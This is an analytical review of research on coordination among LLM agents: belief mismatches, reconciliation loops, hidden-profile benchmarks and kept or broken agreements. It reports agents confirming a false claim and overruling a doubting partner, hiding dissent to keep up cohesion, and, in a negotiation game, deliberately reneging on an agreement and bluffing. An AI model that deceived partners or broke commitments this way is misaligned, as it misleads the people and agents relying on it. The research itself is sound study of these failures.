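Mismatches occurred in 85.0 per cent of failed runs. GPT-5.6-sol, which classified the failures, found that the actor did not pursue its sub-goal in 31.1 per cent and attributed 8.4 per cent to weak planning or execution. The 85.0 per cent is little evidence of what caused the failures, because a run has many handoffs. If a run has six, each with a 26.5 per cent chance of a mismatch, 84 per cent of runs will contain at least one, whether they fail or not. Among all runs in which the actor always pursued its sub-goals, including successful ones, 82.9 per cent contained a mismatch.

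### Supplying the facts

Experiments that change what the agents know give better evidence of a cause. The first used 300 Sokoban boards, each with a sub-goal that was either achievable or blocked. The actor received nothing extra, a state report filled with random values, a control text of similar length, or relevant facts that Opus 5 had read off the board. The actor should return a blocked sub-goal to the planner.

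GPT-5.6-sol did so 94.5 per cent of the time with the relevant facts, compared with 0.4 per cent with nothing extra, 0.1 per cent with a random report and 0.4 per cent with the control text. The small Qwen3-VL-8B did so only 29.2 per cent of the time with the facts, but on achievable sub-goals the share of its first moves that brought it closer rose from 32.2 to 80.9 per cent. The controls mostly rule out an effect of extra text. However, random reports raised GPT-5.6-terra from 39.2 to 58.7 per cent on achievable sub-goals, so part of its rise to 90.2 per cent with the facts may come from the format.

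The second experiment supplied state reports throughout complete games. For GPT-5.6-sol with GPT-5.6-terra as actor, the published results are:

| Source of the supplied report | Mismatch | Planner correct | Actor correct | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 52.0% | 24.1% | 47.2% |
| Opus 5 | 21.3% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 80.1% |
| The game itself | 7.3% | 92.0% | 90.5% | 84.1% |

The baseline looks wrong. The experiment is supposed to cover only Sokoban, but every number in the first row matches this pair's results for Sokoban and MiniGrid combined, and the same is true of the other three pairs tested. In the main results, this pair solves 75.1 per cent of Sokoban runs with no supplied report. If the rows with supplied reports cover only Sokoban, the gain from the game's own reports is about 9 points rather than 37.

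Even with a sound baseline, this experiment could not show that sharing helps. Two agents that both describe a board correctly must agree about it, so giving them true facts raises both accuracy and sharing. An actor that knows where the box is will play better whatever the planner believes. This is clearest in the test with blocked sub-goals, where a planner that sets an impossible sub-goal has misread the board or reasoned badly about it, and the facts helped by giving the actor a reason to object.

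One planner-actor pair comes close to separating the effect of shared beliefs from that of accurate ones. With a Qwen3-VL-32B planner and a Qwen3-VL-8B actor, reports from the game left less mismatch between the two roles' beliefs than reports from Opus 5 (20.0 against 34.5 per cent). The roles' average accuracy was 69 per cent with both sources, and success was slightly lower with reports from the game (32.2 against 35.8 per cent). Greater agreement brought no benefit for this pair, but a single pair with a small difference is too little evidence to show whether agreement helps when accuracy stays the same.

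A proper test would hold accuracy fixed. Suppose each agent receives a report with errors in 20 per cent of the fields. In one condition, both agents get the same errors and so agree on everything. In the other, the errors are independent, and both agents are right on only about 64 per cent of fields (0.8 × 0.8). If the first team did better, the advantage would come from sharing. The first team might well do worse, since agents with different errors can catch each other's mistakes.

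### The reconciliation loop

ConPAct's main method supplies no outside facts. It works as follows:

1. The planner and the actor each report the state without seeing the other's report.
2. A program lists the fields that conflict, with both values. If there are none, the actor makes its move.
3. If there are conflicts, the program pauses the game and sends the list to the actor, with a note that either reading may be wrong. The actor looks at the board again and revises its report and proposed move as needed.
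4. The planner receives the actor's reply and the same list. It also looks again, and keeps or changes its report and sub-goal.
5. The two continue until every field matches, for at most three rounds. The game then resumes with the actor's latest reply.

In the Sokoban example, the list showed that the planner saw a box above the player where the actor saw floor. The actor checked the image, found the box and withdrew its move. This procedure has both agents recheck the evidence, whereas a read-back would have compared the actor's words with the planner's.

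### What the loop adds

The loop improved results for seven of the eight combinations of model pair and game in the main comparison. The last column shows how the planner's model performed playing alone.

| Planner → actor | Game | Pair without loop | Pair with loop | Planner's model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 → Sonnet 5 | Sokoban | 84.2% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| | MiniGrid | 33.1% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
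| GPT-5.6-sol → GPT-5.6-terra | Sokoban | 75.1% | 86.6% | 83.8% |
| | MiniGrid | 38.6% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 → Kimi K2.6 | Sokoban | 57.7% | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| | MiniGrid | 28.3% | 34.2% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B → Qwen3.5-9B | Sokoban | 12.0% | 15.7% | 22.6% |
| | MiniGrid | 13.9% | 13.5% | 22.8% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues highlight the rise from 38.6 to 54.4 per cent on MiniGrid, which brings the GPT pair level with GPT-5.6-sol working alone. In five of the eight rows, the planner's model does clearly better alone. For these mixed pairs, the loop mostly recovers the performance lost by giving the moves to a weaker model. The result is more impressive when GPT-5.6-sol fills both roles. With the loop, that pair solved 92.1 per cent of Sokoban runs and 62.6 per cent of MiniGrid runs, compared with 83.8 and 54.5 per cent for one agent.

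On OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 desktop computer tasks, the loop raised success by only 0.8 to 1.0 points over the better of the two baselines. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, although all four models improved.

The researchers also tested weaker versions of the loop. In one, both agents reviewed their reports but did not learn which fields conflicted. In another, the actor saw the conflicts but the planner's report and sub-goal stayed fixed. For GPT-5.6-sol with GPT-5.6-terra, the results were:

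| Version | Sokoban: repaired | Sokoban: mismatch left | Sokoban: success | MiniGrid: mismatch left | MiniGrid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 57.3% | 75.1% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| Both review, no list of conflicts | 90.8% | 5.3% | 83.2% | 3.1% | 45.7% |
| Actor alone, with the list | 37.7% | 36.5% | 83.4% | 16.8% | 46.8% |
| Both, with the list | 98.0% | 1.2% | 86.6% | 1.0% | 54.4% |

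In the two middle rows, about seven times as much mismatch remained on Sokoban when the actor reviewed alone as when both agents reviewed without a list, yet success was the same. The pattern repeated on MiniGrid and with two copies of GPT-5.6-sol, where success never differed by more than 1.4 points between the two versions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the actor look again rather than from sharing. The full loop did best in every case, so involving both agents and naming the conflicts also helps. But the results for these pairs don't include the accuracy of the reports after correction, so the extra gain could come from fewer errors, greater agreement or better sub-goals.

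In another comparison, resampling conflicting replies did not work as well as having the agents recheck the facts. After a conflict, this method discarded both replies and drew new ones, up to three times, and kept the first pair that agreed. The agents received no feedback and did not discuss their replies. On Sokoban, resampling scored 0.6 to 1.7 points below teams that only filled in the reports. On MiniGrid, it helped one configuration and hurt two.

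ConPAct also did well against Self-Refine, in which one model drafts each move, criticises it and revises it. With GPT-5.6-sol in both roles, ConPAct led by 92.1 to 86.5 per cent on Sokoban and by 62.6 to 51.2 on MiniGrid. With GPT-5.6-terra, it led by 80.5 to 64.1 on Sokoban and by 51.4 to 47.4 on MiniGrid. On Sokoban, however, the mixed pair only matched Self-Refine running on GPT-5.6-sol alone (86.6 against 86.5 per cent). Successful MiniGrid runs also took more moves with ConPAct than with Self-Refine (12.6 against 7.2 when both used GPT-5.6-sol).

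The limit of 60 model calls per Sokoban run may have favoured ConPAct. Self-Refine uses three calls for each move, so it could make at most 20 moves, while ConPAct makes extra calls only after a conflict. This makes ConPAct more efficient, but the comparison doesn't show which method makes better decisions when calls are plentiful.

### When agents agree on a mistake

A repaired mismatch is an improvement only if the agents settle on the right answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured this for small Qwen3-VL models that they had trained to start such discussions themselves. GPT-5.6-sol rewrote recorded games as exchanges between a planner and an actor, adding errors and corrections, and the students learned to produce the corrections but not the errors. These are the states of the paired reports before and after discussion:

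| Planner → actor | Game | Both correct | Same wrong report | Reports differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B → 8B | Sokoban | 72.6 → 77.7% | 6.9 → 9.7% | 20.5 → 12.6% |
| | MiniGrid | 67.0 → 71.1% | 4.0 → 6.2% | 29.0 → 22.7% |
| 32B → 32B | Sokoban | 88.7 → 93.5% | 2.7 → 4.0% | 8.6 → 2.5% |
| | MiniGrid | 78.7 → 83.3% | 4.5 → 6.5% | 16.8 → 10.2% |
| 32B → 8B | Sokoban | 84.0 → 86.7% | 3.1 → 4.5% | 12.9 → 8.8% |
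| | MiniGrid | 61.1 → 68.6% | 4.3 → 8.3% | 34.6 → 23.1% |

After discussion, between 89 and 96 per cent of agreements were correct. That share was slightly lower than before discussion in all six rows of the table, because some disagreements ended in a shared error. For the 8B pair on Sokoban, disagreement fell by 7.9 points, while correct agreement rose by 5.1 points and agreement on a mistake rose by 2.8. Across the table, agreement on mistakes accounted for between a fifth and a third of the net reduction in disagreement.

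When the researchers left the correction replies out of the training targets, discussion added as many shared mistakes as correct agreements. The agents would have done about as well by picking one of the two reports at random in each dispute, if one of them was always right. The full training taught them to do better than that. It also raised the accuracy of each role's first report on Sokoban by 36.5 to 48 points, so agreement alone can't explain the trained teams' higher success.

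Other researchers have raised agreement without raising accuracy. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied how the instructions described the relationships among three agents debating questions with known answers. The agents reached consensus more often, but the proportion of debates that began in disagreement and ended in a unanimous wrong answer rose from 11.2 to 32.0 per cent. Wrong majorities moved to the correct answer at nearly the same rate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found premature consensus, in which agents settle on an answer without checking it, in 1,913 of the 2,677 records with a group decision-making failure.

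### Dialogue between agents that see different places

ConPAct's planner and actor can settle a dispute by looking at the same image. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) studied two agents that had no shared image to check. The agents, a robot and a humanoid, did household tasks in a simulator, such as moving objects between rooms. They started in different rooms, and each kept a private map of what it had seen. Only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch on objects.

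The agents either worked in silence or could send messages. In some conditions a message used up a turn, and in others it was free. The instructions told agents to write sparingly or encouraged them to write more. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the results were:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Both chose the same action | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
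| Messages cost a turn, sparing | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages cost a turn, encouraged | 47.1% | 0.0% | 4.2 |
| Free messages, sparing | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free messages, encouraged | 39.2% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Dialogue almost eliminated duplicated actions, but the teams completed fewer tasks. Success also fell for Claude 3.5 Haiku (by 36.8 points) and Mistral Large (by 5.0) when sending a message used up a turn. The sample size is unclear. The comparison supposedly covers 80 tasks, but four of the five success rates above are impossible with 80 pass-or-fail results, while all five fit 51. If there were 51 tasks, teams that messaged sparingly completed nine fewer than silent teams. The drop recurred across models, so its direction is more credible than its size.

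The researchers then measured whether dialogue brought the agents' beliefs about the house closer together. For observations, they divided the number of things both agents had seen by the number that at least one had seen. For beliefs, they added everything a partner had mentioned to each agent's set and repeated the calculation. When sending a message used up a turn and agents wrote sparingly, the overlap was 0.67 for observations and 0.51 for beliefs, so dialogue appeared to move the agents' beliefs further apart. When the researchers left out objects that neither agent had seen, dialogue instead raised the overlap by 0.19.

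Such objects made up 60 to 69 per cent of those mentioned. When sending a message used up a turn, only 12 per cent of mentions told the receiver about something that the sender had seen and the receiver had not. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that invented references cancelled the benefit of accurate ones. Part of this result comes from the measure, though. It counts a lamp as invented if an agent discusses it before anyone has found it, even if the task names the lamp and the agent is only planning. The calculation also adds the lamp to the receiver's beliefs but not to the sender's, so it records a difference even when both agents are thinking of the same lamp.

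The transcripts are better evidence that false reports did harm. In one run, the agents had to move an electric kettle and other objects to the entryway. The robot announced at the first step that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid, which had just failed to find the kettle, confirmed that this part was complete. When the robot then reported that it could not find the kettle, the humanoid told it that the job was already done. They went on to report placing the kettle on a dining-room chair, although no kettle appears in the simulator's record of the run. The silent team had completed 83 per cent of this task's requirements, and the talking team completed none.

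These agents stated a claim, confirmed it and corrected the partner who doubted it. To use ConPAct's procedure here, one of the two robots would also have had to go to the entryway and look, because they had no common image to recheck.

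## Pooling information that no single agent holds

In the kettle task, each robot saw rooms that the other had not visited. In most teams that divide their work, members likewise have different information. They need to know who has which information and to bring up what only they know, but they don't all need the same knowledge.

### Knowing who knows what

This is the transactive memory that the studies of human teams measured alongside shared mental models. In a shared mental model in the narrow sense, agents hold the same beliefs, as when the mover and the tester both believe that the database moves at 6 a.m. With transactive memory, only their directory of who knows what has to match. The mover doesn't need to know how the tests work, as long as it knows that the tester does. A measure that compared their knowledge of the tests would give this team a low score, even though nothing is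 wrong with the team.

Some agent systems store such a directory. In *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025), a language model updates a shared memory each round with what each agent contributed, what the team has established and what remains open. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), the planner assigns roles using agent profiles and a record of which line-ups suited which tasks. Directories go out of date, and according to *Hivemind* (2026), which deals with human organisations, the work of updating them is why they have not spread beyond small, stable teams. For copies of one model, the most useful entry is probably which documents each agent has read, rather than its assigned role.

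An agent that knows whom to ask can also send much less text. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent a manual of up to 64 yes-or-no decisions and another agent the error code to look up. Without the code, the first agent has to send all 64 answers, which takes 64 bits. If the second agent sends the code first, the code takes 6 bits and the reply takes 1. With a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen models got all 100 cases right when the agent with the code spoke first, and 74 when the other agent sent as many entries as would fit. Compressing the whole manual to fit within the limit removed the difference.

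Agents need to exchange facts as well as opinions. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. If both types are equally common, each agent can only put the chance that the delivery matches the order at 50 per cent, and sharing these estimates doesn't help. If they name the connectors instead, they can tell whether the two match. In a fuller version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the specifications gave it in all 60.

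### The hidden-profile task

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised a test of whether groups pool what their members know. In their hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold alone.

Suppose three agents choose a delivery company for the online shop. All the facts are true and count equally.

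| Fact | Favours | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder is cheaper | Alder | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Alder collects at weekends | Alder | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Birch loses fewer parcels | Birch | ✓ | | |
| Birch insures every parcel | Birch | | ✓ | |
| Birch delivers to the islands | Birch | | | ✓ |

Each agent sees the same two points for Alder and a different one for Birch, so all three vote for Alder. Together they have three points for Birch and two for Alder. Comparing opinions makes the problem worse, because each agent hears that the other two also prefer Alder. It is also not enough for Agent 1 alone to share its private fact, because the others then see a tie and Agent 1 still prefers Alder.

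Shared facts are more likely to come up by chance alone. If each agent mentions any fact it has with a probability of one half, a fact that all three hold comes up 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³), and a private fact 50 per cent. All three private facts come up 12.5 per cent of the time. A 2012 meta-analysis, summarised by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, found that human groups also talked much more about shared than private information, and reached the right answer less often than groups whose members each had all the facts.

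### HiddenBench

For *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and kept 57 of the 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80 per cent of the time with every fact, and at most 20 per cent of the time with only their own facts and no discussion.

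In one task, four agents play village leaders choosing an evacuation route. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge. The other two leaders' facts together rule out the tunnel, which leaves the hill. The agents take turns writing one or two sentences, and nobody tells them that their facts differ.

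Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents given every fact did so 80.7 per cent of the time. The table adds newer models. The DeepSeek-V4 results come from Babu and colleagues, and the DeepSeek-V4.1 results come from *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026). The DeepSeek discussion scores are for the group's vote, and the others are averages over individual members.

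| Group | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65 | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65 | 9.2% | 38.4% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65 | 7.7% | 43.1% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65 | – | 24.6% | 89.7% |

On the three tasks attempted by both people and GPT-4.1, people scored lower than GPT-4.1 when given all the facts but higher after discussion. Discussion closed 54 per cent of the gap for people and 31 per cent for GPT-4.1. Among the original 15 models, Gemini models were the best at pooling information, and neither size nor skill at reasoning alone predicted success. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than with all the facts, and GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion.

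Li and colleagues tried several changes with GPT-4.1 on the three tasks in the table. Telling agents that their facts differed raised accuracy from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7. Accuracy was highest with 15 rounds of discussion and fell to 13.3 per cent with 20, though the drop could be due to chance. The gain from discussion shrank from 34.8 points with three agents to 0.6 with seven. However, each of the larger sizes had only five tasks, groups of six did better than groups of five, and larger groups had more facts to share.

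Li and colleagues argue that agents can combine facts once they have them, but that they don't consider what others might know and have not said. The first claim is well supported. When a program attached all of each agent's facts to its first message, GPT-4.1 scored 92.6 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash 98.2 per cent on 18 of the tasks. An extra agent that summarised each round helped much less, with scores of 24.1 and 71.3 per cent, because a summary can't include a fact that nobody has mentioned. Imel and colleagues found that agents in the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash discussions stated only 1.7 per cent of private facts in full. Their text search would miss paraphrases, but a model that read the whole transcript chose correctly less often than one with no notes (25.6 against 35.9 per cent).

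The second half is less certain, since GPT-4.1 still failed most of the time even when agents were told that their facts differed. Agents may use their one or two sentences to make recommendations. That would explain why a short procedure called Exchange-then-Decide worked. For two rounds, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then sums up the evidence and votes. This procedure brought GPT-4.1 to 80.0 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash to 72.7 per cent, without agents being told that their facts differed.

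The published baselines for this test, 3.7 and 17.3 per cent, exaggerate the gain because they are close to what these models score before any discussion. After ordinary discussion on the full benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored about 34 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash 55.0 per cent. Both models still did considerably better than that with the procedure.

### Consilience: steering the discussion

Exchange-then-Decide follows a fixed script. Consilience, the system that Babu and colleagues built, decides after every message what the group should do next. Each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is, and a program calculates six quantities: the group's uncertainty, its disagreement, how repetitive the last message was, how much new evidence it added, the length of the discussion, and a score for premature consensus. That last score is

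P = p × (1 − G),

where p is the average probability that agents give to the leading option and G, from 0 to 1, is the new evidence in the latest message. The score applies only early in a discussion, when p is above 0.70 and G is below 0.30. If our three agents are 90 per cent sure of Alder after a message with almost nothing new (G = 0.1), P is 0.81.

A controller then picks one of four actions. It can challenge the leading answer, ask an agent to clarify a disagreement, ask for a fact that nobody has shared, or bring in an agent that has said little. Challenges and requests for clarification go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the other two requests go to the one that has spoken least. Only some controllers can end the discussion early. The controller based on fixed rules allows a vote after a minimum number of rounds if the group is confident, disagreement is low and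 P is zero.

Before acting, the program simulates every available action and rejects the controller's choice if it falls too far short of the best one. The paper's statistical guarantee for this step limits how much worse a choice is likely to be by the program's own score for the discussion, but does not guarantee a correct answer.

Averaged over 12 models, Consilience's rule-based controller scored 83 per cent on HiddenBench, compared with about 27 per cent for agents discussing in a fixed order and 70 per cent for agents given all the facts. Its lead over the fully informed agents may not be real, because the controller and the comparison agents seem to have been tested on different tasks. The Consilience scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the comparison scores fit 195 results (65 tasks run three times) but not 45. A difference in tasks is unlikely to explain the lead over fixed-order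 discussion, which is much larger.

It is less clear whether the steering matters. Success stayed high when the program picked at random among the actions that passed its test, and it averaged 80 per cent whether or not a language-model controller decided when to vote. Removing the action that brings in quiet agents lowered success the most. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking each agent for its facts, which Exchange-then-Decide does without any simulation. Babu and colleagues did not include a simple script that does this in their main comparison.

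### Solving a maze with a copy of oneself

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of agents on mazes where, unlike in a hidden-profile task, they could see what information they were missing. Each agent received a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the squares replaced by question marks, and the two maps together showed every square. The agents had to agree on every move, but could describe the maze however they liked. A run's score was the share of the shortest route that the pair had covered, so a pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route scored 0.75.

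The researchers first tested 32 models alone, with either the full map or both half-maps. Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. Then each model worked with a copy of itself, and almost all did worse than they had alone. Small models distilled from larger ones (trained on the larger models' outputs) had the largest drops. Because a single agent could handle both half-maps, the drop came from working as a pair, which includes the work of agreeing on one move at a time as well as any failure to share information.

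A shared map can go wrong when agents read its coordinates differently. In one pair of grok-3 agents, one agent gave positions as row and column, while the other read them as column and row. Checking the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) would not have revealed the mismatch, because those coordinates are the same in either order. If the agents had kept a common record, both would have agreed that it contained "(1,2)" but pictured different squares.

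A good opening message prevented many of these problems. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates, stating where it was and asking for the squares it lacked. When o3 was paired with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if gpt-4.1-mini did. The score also rose substantially when o3 wrote only the opening message and two weak models did the rest. Letting o3 take over later helped less, perhaps because it tended to copy the vaguer style already in use.

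### What early agreement does to a shared record

In the delivery-company example, a program might write a shared situational record after the first round: "All agents recommend Alder, which is cheaper and collects at weekends." The agents' contexts and answers would then match perfectly, but the choice would be wrong and the record would lack the three facts needed to correct it. The design of the medical teams' shared block had the same weakness, because a fact that only one agent held could not count as verified.

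Rewarding agreement makes the omission more likely to last. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, describe this with a simple model. An agent that disagrees with the visible majority hides its view with probability c. If it does, it comes to hold the majority view itself with probability a. If it speaks up, the debate corrects beliefs at a net rate γ. In a group that is almost entirely wrong, the correct minority multiplies each round by

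1 + (1 − c)γ − ca.

It grows only if c is below γ ÷ (γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit is 0.55, so a group will not recover if its dissenters stay quiet more than 55 per cent of the time.

They then tested nine models, including GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini-3.8-flash. When agents were told that the team valued agreement and would judge them on cohesion as well as correctness, they hid their dissent more often and their teams gained less from discussion. Forcing every dissenter to repeat the majority view nearly eliminated the gain. But forcing them all to speak honestly helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the others already said in public what they answered in private. The newer models' problem was more often that they mostly shared facts that supported their own choice, which a rule about honest opinions does not fix.

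A team can make a correct decision even when its record of the facts is inaccurate or incomplete, and the missing facts matter when a later task needs them. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided medical and disaster reports among agents and planted false claims. Teams answered 64.7 per cent of questions correctly but scored 43.1 per cent for the accuracy and completeness of the information they ended up with. Even without false claims, dividing the facts lowered that second score by about 34 per cent and correct answers by 7 to 12 per cent.

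Recording who said what can also mislead agents. Imel and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a complete list of facts, each labelled with the agents who had stated it. When the misleading facts were shared and the useful ones private, accuracy was 72.8 per cent with the labels and 97.2 per cent without them. The model apparently treated four names as four independent confirmations, though all four agents had received the same fact. A directory of sources is still useful for follow-up questions, but the number of names beside a fact should not count as evidence for it.

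Some evidence suggests that agents should not simply favour facts that only one of them knows. In HiddenBench, these private facts always point toward the right answer, so a method can do well by ignoring common knowledge. A small Qwen model scored 91.3 per cent when it saw only the private facts, well above its score when it saw all the facts. Imel and colleagues wrote 480 tasks in which the private facts could be helpful, misleading or irrelevant. On these tasks, keeping the rarest facts worked no better than keeping a random selection (64.0 against 64.5 per cent). Deliberate dissent is also unreliable. In the HiddenBench experiments, making one agent in four argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

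Shared records can work very well when they collect facts before opinions. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of Qwen3.8-27B agents on HiddenBench. In two of the protocols, agents either forwarded their private facts or had them attached to a common record, and these groups scored 88 and 96 per cent. Agents that worked separately for the same number of tokens scored only 65 to 69 per cent, even though they were counted as right if any one of them was.

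## Agreements that agents do not keep

A team can pool its facts and choose well but still fail if its members don't do what they decided. Long before language-model agents existed, researchers had worked out in detail how knowing a plan differs from being committed to it.

### What commitment adds to shared knowledge

Drivers in ordinary traffic know the same rules, see the same signs and can usually predict what the others will do. Cohen and Levesque (1991) point out in *Teamwork* that this shared knowledge does not make their driving teamwork. It becomes teamwork when some of the drivers decide to travel as a convoy, because they then also care whether the group arrives.

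*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses a two-car convoy to show what acting together requires. Driver A leads until driver B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. Even if A would never do that, B may see A take an unexpected turn, wrongly conclude that A has given up, and make other plans.

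Their solution is the joint persistent goal. Two agents have one if they mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved and that both want to achieve it. Mutual belief has the same endless levels as common knowledge, but the belief may be false. Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing, they must also mutually believe that each of them is in one of these states:

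- the agent wants to achieve the goal and does not believe that it has been achieved;
- the agent believes that the goal has been achieved and wants this to be mutually believed;
- the agent believes that the goal is impossible and wants this to be mutually believed.

An agent that privately discovers that the plan cannot work gives up the original goal but takes on the new goal of making the problem known. If the tester in the online shop finds that it lacks permission to stop the tests, it has to tell the mover. The mover can rely on the tester until it hears otherwise. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief, but this is not guaranteed when messages may get lost, as in the coordinated attack problem.

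*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) gives a more flexible account, called SharedPlans. A group has a collaborative plan if its members mutually believe in a recipe, which is a set of steps that may be incomplete, and have plans for the individual steps. Each member must also intend that the whole action succeeds and that the others manage their parts. In the paper's example, Kate makes an appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagna, but she must avoid using the pan when he needs it.

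If Dan finds he can't make the lasagna, he still intends that the dinner succeeds. He therefore has a reason to do whatever would help, which usually includes telling Kate. But if he gives up on the dinner altogether, he tells Kate only when another of his intentions gives him a reason to, such as wanting to cook with her again. Grosz and Kraus note that designers can choose whether to build agents that explain themselves when they leave.

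The stricter rule has an advantage for agent teams, because a partner that leaves silently looks just like one that is still working. Grosz and Kraus describe early evidence from Jennings, who used a version of the joint-intention theory to build a system for managing electricity transportation. In his experiments, agents seemed to waste less work when they told the group that they could not do their part.

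Both theories assume that an intention lasts from one action to the next. A language model's commitment lasts only if text in its context leads the model to act on it, or if a program makes it do so. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests whether an agent that makes a promise also makes a tool call that would let it keep the promise. For example, an agent that promises to check a server tomorrow has to schedule the check, or nothing will start it. The test does not compare the details of the call with the promise, so an agent that scheduled the check for the wrong day could still pass.

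### A game about limited supplies

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested whether agents keep agreements in a negotiation game. Two agents buy from a shared supply of, for example, 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each has its own budget and three private projects, which turn particular combinations of resources into points. In each of four rounds, the agents send up to five messages each and then choose their purchases separately. If their combined orders for any resource exceed the supply, the game cancels the round and neither agent scores.

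The researchers varied how much the agents' goals conflicted, using the ratio

compatibility = highest possible joint score ÷ (agent 1's highest score alone + agent 2's highest score alone).

At 1.0, both agents can get their best result in the same round. At 0.5, the most they can earn together is half the sum of what each could earn if it had the whole supply. The researchers also varied whether the projects changed each round and whether one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds. They tested all six pairings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, including each model with itself, and ran ten games per pairing in each of twelve conditions, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

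They used only scenarios that every model could solve alone at the first attempt when it had all the information. The arithmetic was therefore within the models' abilities. To measure the value of talking, they also ran games in which copies of the same model chose their purchases without exchanging messages. Efficiency is the joint score as a share of the best possible joint score:

| Compatibility of goals | Efficiency, silent | Efficiency, talking | Rounds within supply, silent | Rounds within supply, talking |
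|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Talking helped the agents a great deal even when their goals were fully compatible, because they still had to settle on one of several good plans. In the most competitive games, though, agents that talked still missed more than a third of the possible joint score.

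Some of that loss came from agents settling too early. The agents asked for equal amounts of a resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. When one agent proposed a specific purchase for the other, Claude accepted 44 per cent of the time and GPT-5 mini 21 per cent. Agents usually made such proposals in the opening message, before either agent had explained what it needed.

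In other rounds, the agents reached a workable agreement and then broke it. In one game, agent B proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood, leaving 8 stone and 2 wood for agent A. This would have let each complete a project worth 9 points. A accepted and submitted its order. B then recalculated its purchase, found that 10 wood would let it run its project twice, and ordered 2 stone and 10 wood. Their orders totaled 12 wood, but only 10 were available, so both scored zero.

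B probably forgot its promise rather than deliberately breaking it. The agreed split used all the wood, so B could not gain by taking more if A kept its side. Yao and colleagues say that B's private reasoning did not refer to the agreement, but B did assume that A had taken about "5-8 stone as discussed", so it apparently remembered A's stone but overlooked A's wood.

In another game, an agent proposed to take 6 stone, and its partner placed an order based on that. The agent then announced that it would take all 10, but too late for the partner to respond. A duty to announce changes is useful only if the partner can still act on the announcement.

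Other agents broke their word deliberately. One wrote privately that its partner had lied and could not be trusted, hinted that it would buy fiber, and bought silicon instead. The instructions partly encouraged this by telling each agent to maximise its own reward and including the line "I should bluff" in a sample of private reasoning. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate breakdowns in understanding from rational defection.

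### When both agents can see everything

Yao and colleagues then removed the uncertainty about what the other agent wanted. In another 120 games, the instructions showed both agents' projects to both of them before they talked. This is a shared situational record, and comparing these games with the ordinary ones tests whether shared knowledge is enough to make agents keep agreements. The researchers used one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini:

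| Measure | Projects private | Projects shown to both |
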